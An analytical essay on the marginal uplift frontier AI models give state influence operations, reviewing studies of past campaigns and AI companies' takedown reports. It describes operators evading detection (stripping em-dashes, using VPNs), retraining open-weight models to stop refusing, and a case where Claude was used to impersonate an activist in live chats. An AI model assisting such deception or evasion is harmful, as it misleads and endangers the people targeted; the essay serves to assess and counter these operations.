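# How much do frontier AI models add to state influence operations?

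## What an influence operation needs and what "marginal uplift" means

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. States target foreign voters, rival governments, and their own citizens at home and in exile. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the original "troll farm", began in 2013 by renting offices in St Petersburg. It relied heavily on social media advertising in 2015 and 2016, and by early 2020 people associated with it were working from Ghana under the guise of a local charity, as Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) recount in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*.

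Many campaigns now also use language models, the AI systems that write text on request in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic, covers eight months in which the company blocked users with malicious aims. The radio station WDBO reported that nine of the cases were influence campaigns from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions.

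DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns move public opinion. A state that already employs writers gains less from an AI model than the number of machine-written posts would suggest. Estimating how much less requires knowing what the work consists of and what the state would have done without the model.

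### The chain of tasks

Computer security specialists describe a cyberattack as a "kill chain", a series of steps that a defender can stop by breaking any one of them. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, proposed treating influence campaigns the same way, and many versions followed. Nimmo and Hutchins, drawing on their experience of Meta's investigations, list ten links, from acquiring email addresses and accounts to trying to survive a takedown. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a chain that runs from reconnaissance to the point when targets change their minds or act. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes DISARM, a catalogue of tactics that has four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess.

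To judge what a language model adds, it is enough to divide an influence operation into six tasks: choosing aims and audiences, making content, building personas and front organisations, distributing the content, avoiding detection, and reporting to superiors. These tasks don't follow a strict order. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) warns that the stages of an operation overlap, repeat and run in parallel, and Nimmo and Hutchins note that many operators skip some of them.

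Choosing aims and audiences is desk work, and a model can do much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a takedown report, a company's public account of operations it found and removed. It describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The draft plan had six parts. One was to send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and another was to stir up anger over American tariffs.

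The obvious use of a model in an influence operation is to write content. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected models to help most where propagandists don't know their audience's language or culture well. They also pointed out that investigators often catch campaigns by searching for copied text, which a model can avoid by wording every post differently.

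Personas and front organisations (seemingly independent outlets, think tanks or charities that an operation secretly controls) need more than text. African news sites ran articles that a Russian-origin account had written with ChatGPT, many under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched the profile of a St Petersburg law student. A model can write such a person's biography and articles in minutes, but some fronts have depended on real people. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI tied to Russian operators in August 2026, listed among its affiliates at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none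 of them had heard of the institute. A second Russian front, the Social Research Center, recruited staff in Latin America who apparently believed the job was genuine. Much of what it published was their own research rather than AI text, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Models help least with distribution. A model can draft a pitch to an editor or write code that logs in to many accounts at once, but it can't supply followers. One case involving Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, is close to a natural experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted six of them. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably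 explained the gap better than anything about the text. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and their wording did differ, but wording seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than two thousand to one.

Avoiding detection depends partly on writing style. Operators have asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to leave out em-dashes, which readers associate with AI. On one Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled. Platforms also look at internet addresses, email providers and account creation dates. A model can advise on these, but someone still has to obtain the accounts and phone numbers.

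Operators also use AI models for paperwork, which makes up a surprising share of the recorded use. The Russians behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a similar use by Chinese operators, who produced internal documents detailing their work for their bosses. Writing better status reports this way saves operators time but does not itself reach voters.

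### Defining marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the extra effect an actor gets from a tool, compared with the best alternative open to that actor:

marginal uplift = E(effect | actor with the tool) − E(effect | actor with the best alternative)

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the campaign might turn out. An average is useful here because most posts get almost no attention and an occasional one spreads widely. The actor, aim and budget are the same in both terms. If a model saves money, the saving adds to the uplift only through what the actor buys with it. The best alternative is whatever the actor would use instead, such as staff, older software, a different model or a paid account.

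The Takaichi campaign shows why the second term is easy to forget. After ChatGPT refused to help, the user returned about two weeks later with a status report to polish. The campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, roughly as drafted. So the right measure of ChatGPT's planning help would be the difference between the campaign that happened and the one that would have happened if ChatGPT had cooperated, and nobody can observe the second. But the actual campaign struggled to find any audience (no video that OpenAI found had more than four views), and a tidier plan alone seems unlikely to have fixed that.

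### Weights, open-weight models and hosted access

A language model is stored as a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Most people have hosted access to the models they use, rather than access to the weights. The model runs on its maker's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The maker can therefore refuse requests, read what suspicious accounts are doing, and ban them. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so operators there use virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Through hosted access, Anthropic may also see an operation while the operators are still building it, whereas a social media company sees it once its posts circulate,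 as WDBO reported.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, including by retraining it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this.

Theft would put a closed model's weights in roughly the same position, except that only the thief would have them. Goldstein and colleagues mentioned theft as a route to models in 2023. They listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model must exist, the propagandist must have access to it, there must be a way to spread the output, and the output must affect the people who see it. Stealing weights provides access but doesn't directly help to spread the output or make it affect people.

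### Three comparisons that people confuse

With those terms in place, "how much does AI help?" splits into separate questions, each with its own best alternative.

A comparison of AI with no AI is meant to measure what any language model adds for an actor who would otherwise rely on human writers, translators and templates. The evidence includes studies of a campaign before and after it adopted AI, and experiments that test machine-written propaganda against human-written propaganda.

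Comparing a frontier model with an open-weight model measures what the most capable systems add for an actor who could download a free one. The open-weight model can already write fluent posts in many languages, so any uplift from the frontier model has to come from harder work, such as sustaining conversations or running many accounts with little supervision.

Comparing stolen weights with hosted access keeps the model the same and changes who controls it. The thief avoids refusals, monitoring and bans, and can retrain the model at will, but has to supply the hardware. For a task the hosted model already does without refusing, such as tidying a work report, stealing the weights provides secrecy but doesn't improve the text.

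The three add up:

E(stolen) − E(no AI) = [E(stolen) − E(hosted)] + [E(hosted) − E(open-weight)] + [E(open-weight) − E(no AI)]

The total on the left can be large even when the first bracket, which concerns weight security, is close to zero. A study showing that AI propaganda persuades as well as human propaganda is little evidence about that bracket, because a hosted or open-weight model could have written the same text. Brackets can also be negative. A hosted model that refuses half of an operator's requests may be less useful than a weaker open-weight model that refuses none, in which case the open-weight model is the thief's best alternative. The uplift from theft is the stolen model's usefulness minus that of the better alternative.

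Operators' choices give some evidence of how these options rank, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to write complaints about American data centres. The group risked a ban even though Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI called this ironic and did not know the reason. The group may have preferred ChatGPT's English or found it easier to use ChatGPT than to set up its own model. Most of the posts got little or no observable engagement.

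### From posts to changed minds

Where the aim is persuasion, the effect of a campaign breaks down into four terms:

effect = items produced × real people reached per item × persuasion effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts

The persuasion effect is the average change in attitude that a message causes, measured in percentage points against a control group that did not see it. An effect of one point means that roughly one more person in every hundred comes to agree with the message. The product is then the number of people whose views are still changed some time later.

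Because the terms multiply, a gain in one is worth only what the others allow. Take invented figures: 10,000 posts, 20 real readers each, a one-point effect, half of which lasts. That makes 1,000 people. If a model doubles the number of posts and the readers per post halve, the operation has gained nothing:

10,000 × 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 20,000 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,000

Readers per post may well fall as a campaign posts more, because its followers have limited attention and busier fake accounts are easier to spot. Even if the number holds steady, it may be too low for the extra posts to matter. With one real reader per hundred posts, doubling output from 50 posts to 100 adds half a reader on average.

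Real figures can look more like the second case. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) drew over 300 shares or comments. These are the operators' own figures. Shares and comments are also a poor measure of readership, because fake accounts often share and comment on each other's posts, which is why the second term specifies real people.

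The same formula gives the uplift. If a tool multiplies the four terms by a, b, c and d, then

marginal uplift = effect with the best alternative × (abcd − 1)

If output rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the added effect is nine times the old one, which is still very little if the old effect was close to zero. The formula also allows for a model to matter a great deal. A chatbot that argues with one person at a time reaches few people per conversation but might persuade each of them far more than a post would. *SCOTCH* (2021), an Atlantic Council guide for analysts, describes the same trade-off, saying that less convincing material that spreads widely may achieve as much as very convincing material that does not.

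The formula is only a rough approximation. It counts a person who sees ten posts as ten people, which overstates the effect unless each new post persuades as much as the first. Its terms also depend on one another, since people who follow a partisan account may already agree with it, leaving little for its posts to change in their views.

### Aims other than persuasion

Some operations need an audience of only one person, or none. In August 2023, fake obituaries and gravestone photographs of the Chinese dissident Jie Lijian spread online; the ChatGPT user later said this was his colleagues' work. The same user claimed that operators had goaded another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X was restricting his account in November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm why. It makes more sense to measure these operations by whether the target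 stops speaking, loses followers or loses the account, because multiplying posts by readers doesn't capture that harm.

Some operations aim to provoke a government. A smear that few people believed can still force an official denial, which spreads it to people who follow the news. Operators can even do this with almost no content. In 2018, after losing about a hundred Instagram accounts, the Internet Research Agency claimed that it had already decided the outcome of the American midterm elections. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "perception hacking". The claim was ridiculed, but it would have done the damage by itself if officials had taken it seriously. To assess operations like these, one has to look at how officials and journalists responded.

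The usual measures also fail to capture the slow cultivation of contacts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts, is well suited to campaigns that seek virality but poorly suited to campaigns that aim to build relationships inside a community.

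Operators sometimes produce content mainly to satisfy their superiors. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, the instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. OpenAI judged that the activity seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement, although some regional news outlets did print the campaign's articles. A language model gives an operator with a quota a large and immediate uplift, because the superior is counting output. This partly explains why operators would adopt AI quickly even if it changed no minds abroad, and it makes adoption a poor guide to the danger.

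## What past campaigns achieved before generative AI

Assessing what AI adds to influence operations requires knowing what they achieved without it. Platforms can count posts and shares, but SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) points out that describing flows of information is different from measuring their effects. To measure an effect, researchers have to compare people who encountered the campaign with similar people who didn't.

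*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarised a review of 82 studies that made such a comparison, published between 1995 and 2020. It concluded that some operations do change beliefs and behaviour. The best evidence covers either populations that had followed a newspaper, radio station or television channel for four to thirty years, or social media users over a few days. No study covered weeks or months, which is how long an election campaign lasts. Only 21 of the 82 dealt with social media, and none compared one tactic with another. *Mass media, propaganda, and social influence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the same studies and reached the same conclusion, but warned that the effects were small.

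Only one of the 82 studies tested a foreign state's attempt to sway voters in a democracy through social media, which has been governments' main worry since 2016.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

That one study is *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact...* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019). Bateman and colleagues describe it as a study of the 2016 election, but its main data come from a year later. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week the same questions in October and again in November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a list of 4,256 accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), which let them identify respondents who had followed, liked or retweeted one of these accounts, or had a friend who mentioned one. About 19 per cent had at least one of these connections at some point.

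The researchers looked for changes in six measures, including how people felt about the other party, how liberal or conservative they were, and how many political accounts they followed. They found no significant effect on any of them. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect, because its before-and-after comparison only works for people who first encountered the trolls between the two surveys. There were 44 such people, compared with 1,106 who never encountered the trolls.

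Bail and colleagues tried to address this by adding YouGov surveys from before and after those two months. The longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, gave them 213 people who had interacted with a troll. They again detected no effect, even among people who had done so three or more times. But the additional surveys had only one usable question, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and people's answers to it may change more slowly than their answers to other questions. Twitter had also suspended many of the troll accounts in early 2017, reducing the number active on a typical day from about 300 to about 100. The sample also excluded independents.

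Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 US election. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as state-run.

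Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) in their Twitter feeds. But 1 per cent of their 1,496 respondents, about fifteen people, accounted for 70 per cent of all the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The typical respondent had no IRA posts in their feed in any given week of the final month before the election. The few heavy recipients raised the average to about four a day, compared with 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians. The campaign wanted to win votes for Donald Trump, but respondents who called themselves strong Republicans, and so were already likely to vote for him, had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

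Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds had changed more between the surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the two candidates were, or their voting.

The study does not rule out small effects on attitudes. The researchers could exclude effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on 17 of 18 measures (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). They also cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements about political issues shifted opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. The IRA could therefore have been several times as persuasive as professional advertisers without this study detecting it, although the study's estimates were close to zero.

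The estimate for votes is more precise. The best estimate is that the campaign lowered Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If they were spread evenly across the electorate, even the top of that range comes to about 0.16 per cent of all voters, which would change the margin by about 0.33 points if all of them switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. Clinton would have needed Wisconsin to win the election, and Trump won it by 0.77 points. An effect from Twitter large enough to decide the election therefore looks very unlikely, but it can't be ruled out entirely, because the posts weren't assigned at random and the people who received them may have differed from the rest in ways the surveys missed.

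The study also does not rule out several other ways the campaign could have influenced people. It covers only Twitter, and Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. The researchers could see which posts were in a person's feed, but not which the person read. Because strong Republicans received most of the posts, the results give little evidence of how the same posts would have affected other people. According to earlier research that Bail and colleagues cite, the IRA tried to discourage African Americans from voting by spreading negative messages about Clinton.

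National surveys are especially likely to miss effects on small groups. Anecdotal evidence suggests that IRA accounts got American activists to attend rallies. Fifty people at a rally can matter if there is a fight or a television crew, but a national survey of 1,496 people would probably not include any of them. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* mentions a working paper that found that Twitter users tweeted at a different rate, and in a different tone, after automated IRA accounts contacted them. The finding is correlational, but it concerns the people most directly targeted.

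News coverage is even harder to account for. Newspaper readers can learn about the trolls without using Twitter, so people with no IRA posts in their feeds are not a clean control group. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may then have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. These effects are speculative, but the study's data can't rule them out.

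### Television and overt state media

The clearest evidence that foreign propaganda can move votes comes from Russian television in Ukraine. Russia's analogue signal crosses the border, and the terrain determines which settlements receive it. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places with good reception to neighbouring places with none in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. Because people didn't choose where the signal would reach, this study is much closer to an experiment than the Twitter studies are.

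Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas report that a survey of individual voters indicated it had changed people's minds, not just brought existing supporters to the polls. But it mostly persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia. Those with strong pro-Western views either ignored it or moved the other way. Russia gained overall because the area studied had a long record of voting for pro-Russian candidates, and the same broadcasts in western Ukraine might well have lost it votes. The study can't separate the effect of a single news programme from that of a channel people had lived with for years.

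Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) compared television with social media in *Donetsk don't tell*. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, they asked 903 Ukrainians which media they used and whether they had heard, and agreed with, each of fifteen Russian-sponsored narratives, such as the claim that the United States had built a network of biological laboratories in Ukraine. People who watched three television channels belonging to Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, were more likely to agree with fourteen of the fifteen. People who followed anonymous Telegram channels known for disinformation were no more likely to agree with any of them. Followers of partisan YouTube channels had heard many of the narratives but weren't more likely to believe them.

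The television channels also had a far bigger audience. Over 20 per cent of respondents watched one of them regularly, whereas the five Telegram channels had about 428,000 subscribers in total, less than 1 per cent of the population.

These are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way. More respondents agreed with each narrative than had heard it, so the propaganda was often repeating what people already thought, and viewers may have picked channels that suited their opinions. Even if television caused the whole difference, its effect was limited, since regular viewers of Medvedchuk's channels were only 13 per cent more likely to want closer relations with Russia. Maschmeyer and colleagues suggest that Russia invaded partly because years of such propaganda had failed to persuade Ukraine.

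The political scientist Daniel Mattingly and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). They asked people in 19 countries about the Chinese and American political systems before and after showing them videos. One group watched four videos from the state broadcaster China Global Television Network, a second watched four from American government outlets such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a control group watched films about nature (Domino Theory, *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*). In the control group, 16 per cent preferred the Chinese political model to the American one, compared with 54 per cent of those who watched the Chinese videos (The Diplomat, 2024).

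The 38-point gap is far larger than any effect in the social media studies, but it appeared in people who had just watched four videos and no opposing messages. SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?* reports that preference for China's system rose by only 6 points among people who saw both countries' messages. That group also saw half as many Chinese videos, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Outside an experiment, most people see plenty of competing messages, and few choose to watch Chinese state television. Freedom House (2022) found that Chinese state outlets had struggled to win a mainstream audience in the United States while American opinion of Beijing was getting worse. CSIS's *Chinese State Media Abroad More Effective Than Expected* also notes that views of China have been declining overall, except in some countries.

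These broadcasters didn't hide who they were, as influence operations do, so they are only loosely comparable to troll accounts. Hiding might help, because viewers who know a message comes from a foreign government can discount it. Bateman and colleagues mention a field experiment in Taiwan in which pro-Beijing media backfired among people who disliked China or who linked the outlet to its government. But an anonymous account lacks the reputation and regular audience of an established channel. Many people also don't believe the message wherever they see it. Becker (2024), in *Study shows impact of Russian social media campaigns less pronounced*, reports on a survey across several countries in which most people, including regular social media users, rejected Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine.

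### Routes that bypass mass persuasion

Some of the best-known operations didn't depend on building their own audience. In 2016 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers and the email account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, according to a 2018 US indictment. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of the committee's emails three days before the party's convention. Some showed staff favouring Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders, and within two days the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation. WikiLeaks published Podesta's emails in instalments from 7 October until the election.

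Here American newsrooms supplied the audience because the emails were real and newsworthy. The resignation is about as clear an effect as any influence operation has had. The effect on votes is harder to establish. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably changed the news agenda enough to help Trump win, but every voter lived through the same coverage, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. The first Podesta emails also came out on the same day as a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of the two stories. Eady and colleagues left the hacking out of their study, so their null result has no bearing on it.

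The Soviet story that the United States had created AIDS spread much more slowly. In July 1983 an Indian newspaper with Soviet backing, *Patriot*, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had made the virus at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Hardly anyone noticed. The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the claim in October 1985, and a retired East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, wrote it up in a form that looked scientific. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and about 30 languages, by the American government's count.

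The KGB's story that AIDS came from a US government laboratory also seems to have lasted. In a survey of 500 African Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, more than a quarter agreed with that claim. Nobody knows how many would have believed it without the KGB. Similar rumours had started independently in the United States, and Black Americans had good reason to distrust government doctors after the Tuskegee study, in which officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Soviet operation probably did more to spread the idea abroad than to create the belief in the United States. In any case, it needed very little text, but it took several years and relied on editors willing to print the story.

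Romania's 2024 presidential election is now the most cited case, and the hardest to interpret. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days later, the president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts becoming active in the last two weeks of the campaign, as well as undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Generative AI was widely available by then, but the allegations were mainly about coordinated accounts and paid promotion, which are older methods.

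The declassified documents contained little direct evidence of Russian control and did not measure how many votes the TikTok videos won. Those who see the case as proof that a covert campaign can win an election cite the speed of Georgescu's rise and the similarity between the TikTok activity and Russian operations elsewhere. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. Romanian prosecutors have since alleged a wider Russian campaign.

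In the May 2025 rerun, with Georgescu barred from standing, another far-right candidate, George Simion, took about 41 per cent of the first-round vote before losing the run-off. This suggests that a large part of the electorate wanted a candidate of that kind, whatever happened on TikTok, though anger at the annulment may have increased Simion's vote. It is clearer that suspicion of an operation was enough to get a national election cancelled. A state that wants to discredit democracy could count that as a success even if its videos changed few votes.

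### What operators tell their paymasters

In 2024, outsiders got to read some of the records that influence operators keep of their own achievements. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian company that works for the Kremlin, was behind "Doppelganger", a campaign that put false stories on copies of real news sites. The copies imitated *Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and Fox News, among others, at web addresses that differed from the originals only in their endings, such as .ltd or .online. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* notes that the stories were often badly written. In September 2024 the US Justice Department released documents about the campaign, and a few weeks later the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that it had received hacked files from inside the operation (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). CREST's *The Deceptors* puts the leak at over 2,700 internal documents.

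Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files for his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself". He concluded that the agency's managers exaggerated their success to the officials who paid them, and that alarmed coverage in the West gave them some of their best material for doing so. The agency sent Moscow reports of investigations, sanctions and warnings by Western governments as evidence that the campaign was hurting the enemy. It also presented its own output as an achievement. According to journalists at VSquare, who worked on the leak, it claimed 33.9 million comments for the first four months of 2024, a figure that doesn't show how many people read them.

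Outside estimates are much lower. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used 480 screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already found. It estimates that the advertisements drew a little over 123,000 clicks in the European Union after July 2023 and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is roughly $2.75 a click, and the visitors may have left the page within seconds or been checking whether it was fake.

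Pamment and Tsurtsumia agree in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact, and add that countermeasures strengthened the agency's position. Some of the agency's work did find an audience. Leaked chats tie it to a fake video report that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. The video got millions of views before journalists debunked it. But the agency had strong reason to advertise its successes and hide its failures, so its files, though good evidence of what it made, are poor evidence of whether that work influenced anyone.

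### Too few readers who could be persuaded

Of the four factors in the decomposition (items produced, people reached, persuasion per person and how much of it lasts), the number of items produced rarely limited these campaigns. The IRA published more than 57,000 posts on Twitter in 2016, by a count that Bail and colleagues cite, yet most Americans on the platform saw almost none of them. Ten times as many posts would have raised average exposure from four a day to forty, still well below the 106 a day from news organisations. If the old pattern had held, 98 per cent of the extra exposure would have gone to the same tenth of users.

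The campaigns lacked reach, particularly among people who might still change their minds, and had little control over it. Ferrara (2026), in *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, analysed 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns and found that the operations' own accounts supplied between 0.10 and 5.31 per cent of the reach of their most successful posts. The rest came from outsiders who chose to share them. Similarly, by election day in 2016, between 75 and 80 per cent of exposures to the IRA's posts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users.

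The second constraint was how much a campaign persuaded each person, which is hard to separate from the first. The people who saw the most IRA posts already agreed with them, so a weak effect on them doesn't prove that the posts would have been equally weak on undecided voters. The effects were larger in the Ukrainian and Chinese cases, but those audiences had either had access to a television channel for years or agreed to watch four videos. Hardly any studies have measured how long the effects last.

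More output could have helped in one way, by giving operators more chances to produce something that spread. Reach was also extremely uneven among the operators' accounts, with 1 per cent of the IRA's accounts producing 89 per cent of the Russian posts in people's feeds. If nobody can predict which account or story will catch on, an operation that can make many attempts at little expense will succeed more often. The Dubai apartment story may have been a success of this kind. The value of extra attempts depends on whether outsiders keep sharing at the same rate as the volume grows, which the studies of these older campaigns didn't test.

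## What takedown reports show about operations that use AI

Most public knowledge of influence operations that use AI comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny, and Anthropic described nine in September 2026. Investigators at these companies can read the operators' prompts, so they know in detail what the operators asked the model to do. They know much less about what happened to the text after it was posted, which both companies describe using the Breakout Scale.

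### The Breakout Scale

Someone investigating a live operation usually has no way to poll its audience. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed tracking something easier to observe: how far the content travels beyond the community where the operators first planted it. The scale has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform. In 2017 a Polish network posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing political protesters of being fake. Nobody else took it up, and the traffic fell to zero within a couple of hours.
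2. The content spreads to new communities on a single platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them. The Chinese network Spamouflage had hundreds of accounts across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2019, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts.
3. Real users spread the content on several platforms, but the mainstream media don't pick it up. Nimmo's examples are the Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories in their early days. He expects few operations to stay here for long, because a story that spreads this widely tends to attract reporters.
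4. Mainstream media repeat the content. In January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article about Starbucks's offer of jobs to refugees. Hostile coverage counts too.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats the content. In September 2016 Donald Trump claimed in a speech that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, a story that the Russian outlet Sputnik had helped to spread.
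6. The content leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. The leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails qualifies because the committee's chair resigned.

Nimmo acknowledges that a rating indicates potential impact, which may differ from actual impact. A politician might repeat a false story in a debate and persuade nobody. Even a Category Six operation can achieve very little. For example, in May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to that side's rally, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt.

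A rating can also depend on a single judgement, as it did for "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI banned in 2024 and again in 2025. The operation ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, along with accounts on several social media platforms, which made it at least a Category Two. To reach Category Three, its content had to spread among real users. In October 2024 OpenAI thought it had, mainly because several British websites appeared to have agreed "information partnerships" with the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that these partnerships were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) therefore lowered the rating from Category Three to Category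 Two.

By then the operators were using AI in more complicated ways. They had ChatGPT write video scripts in Russian, break them into two-sentence pieces, turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video model, and translate the full scripts into French. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the videos. A caption in one video had a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that nobody who knew French had checked the caption. The YouTube channel drew about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and the most-watched TikTok video had 63,300 views. But OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news media had cited them, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

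Those views did not affect the rating, because the scale measures movement between communities, not audience size. This produces some odd rankings. Rybar, the Russian network, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel alone, and OpenAI rated its campaign at the top of Category Three. The campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina almost certainly reached fewer people, and its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers each. But OpenAI rated it higher, at the low end of Category Four, because some regional news sites ran its articles.

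### Operations that don't need an audience

The scale also works poorly for operations that build relationships instead of seeking wide exposure. Anthropic raised this objection in April 2025 after finding a commercial operation that did this. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a replacement framework that would also cover individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and the information contained in the models.

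In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic rated the operation 2, based on how its articles and videos had spread. The impersonation could have put some of the activist's contacts in serious danger, but the scale does not measure that risk.

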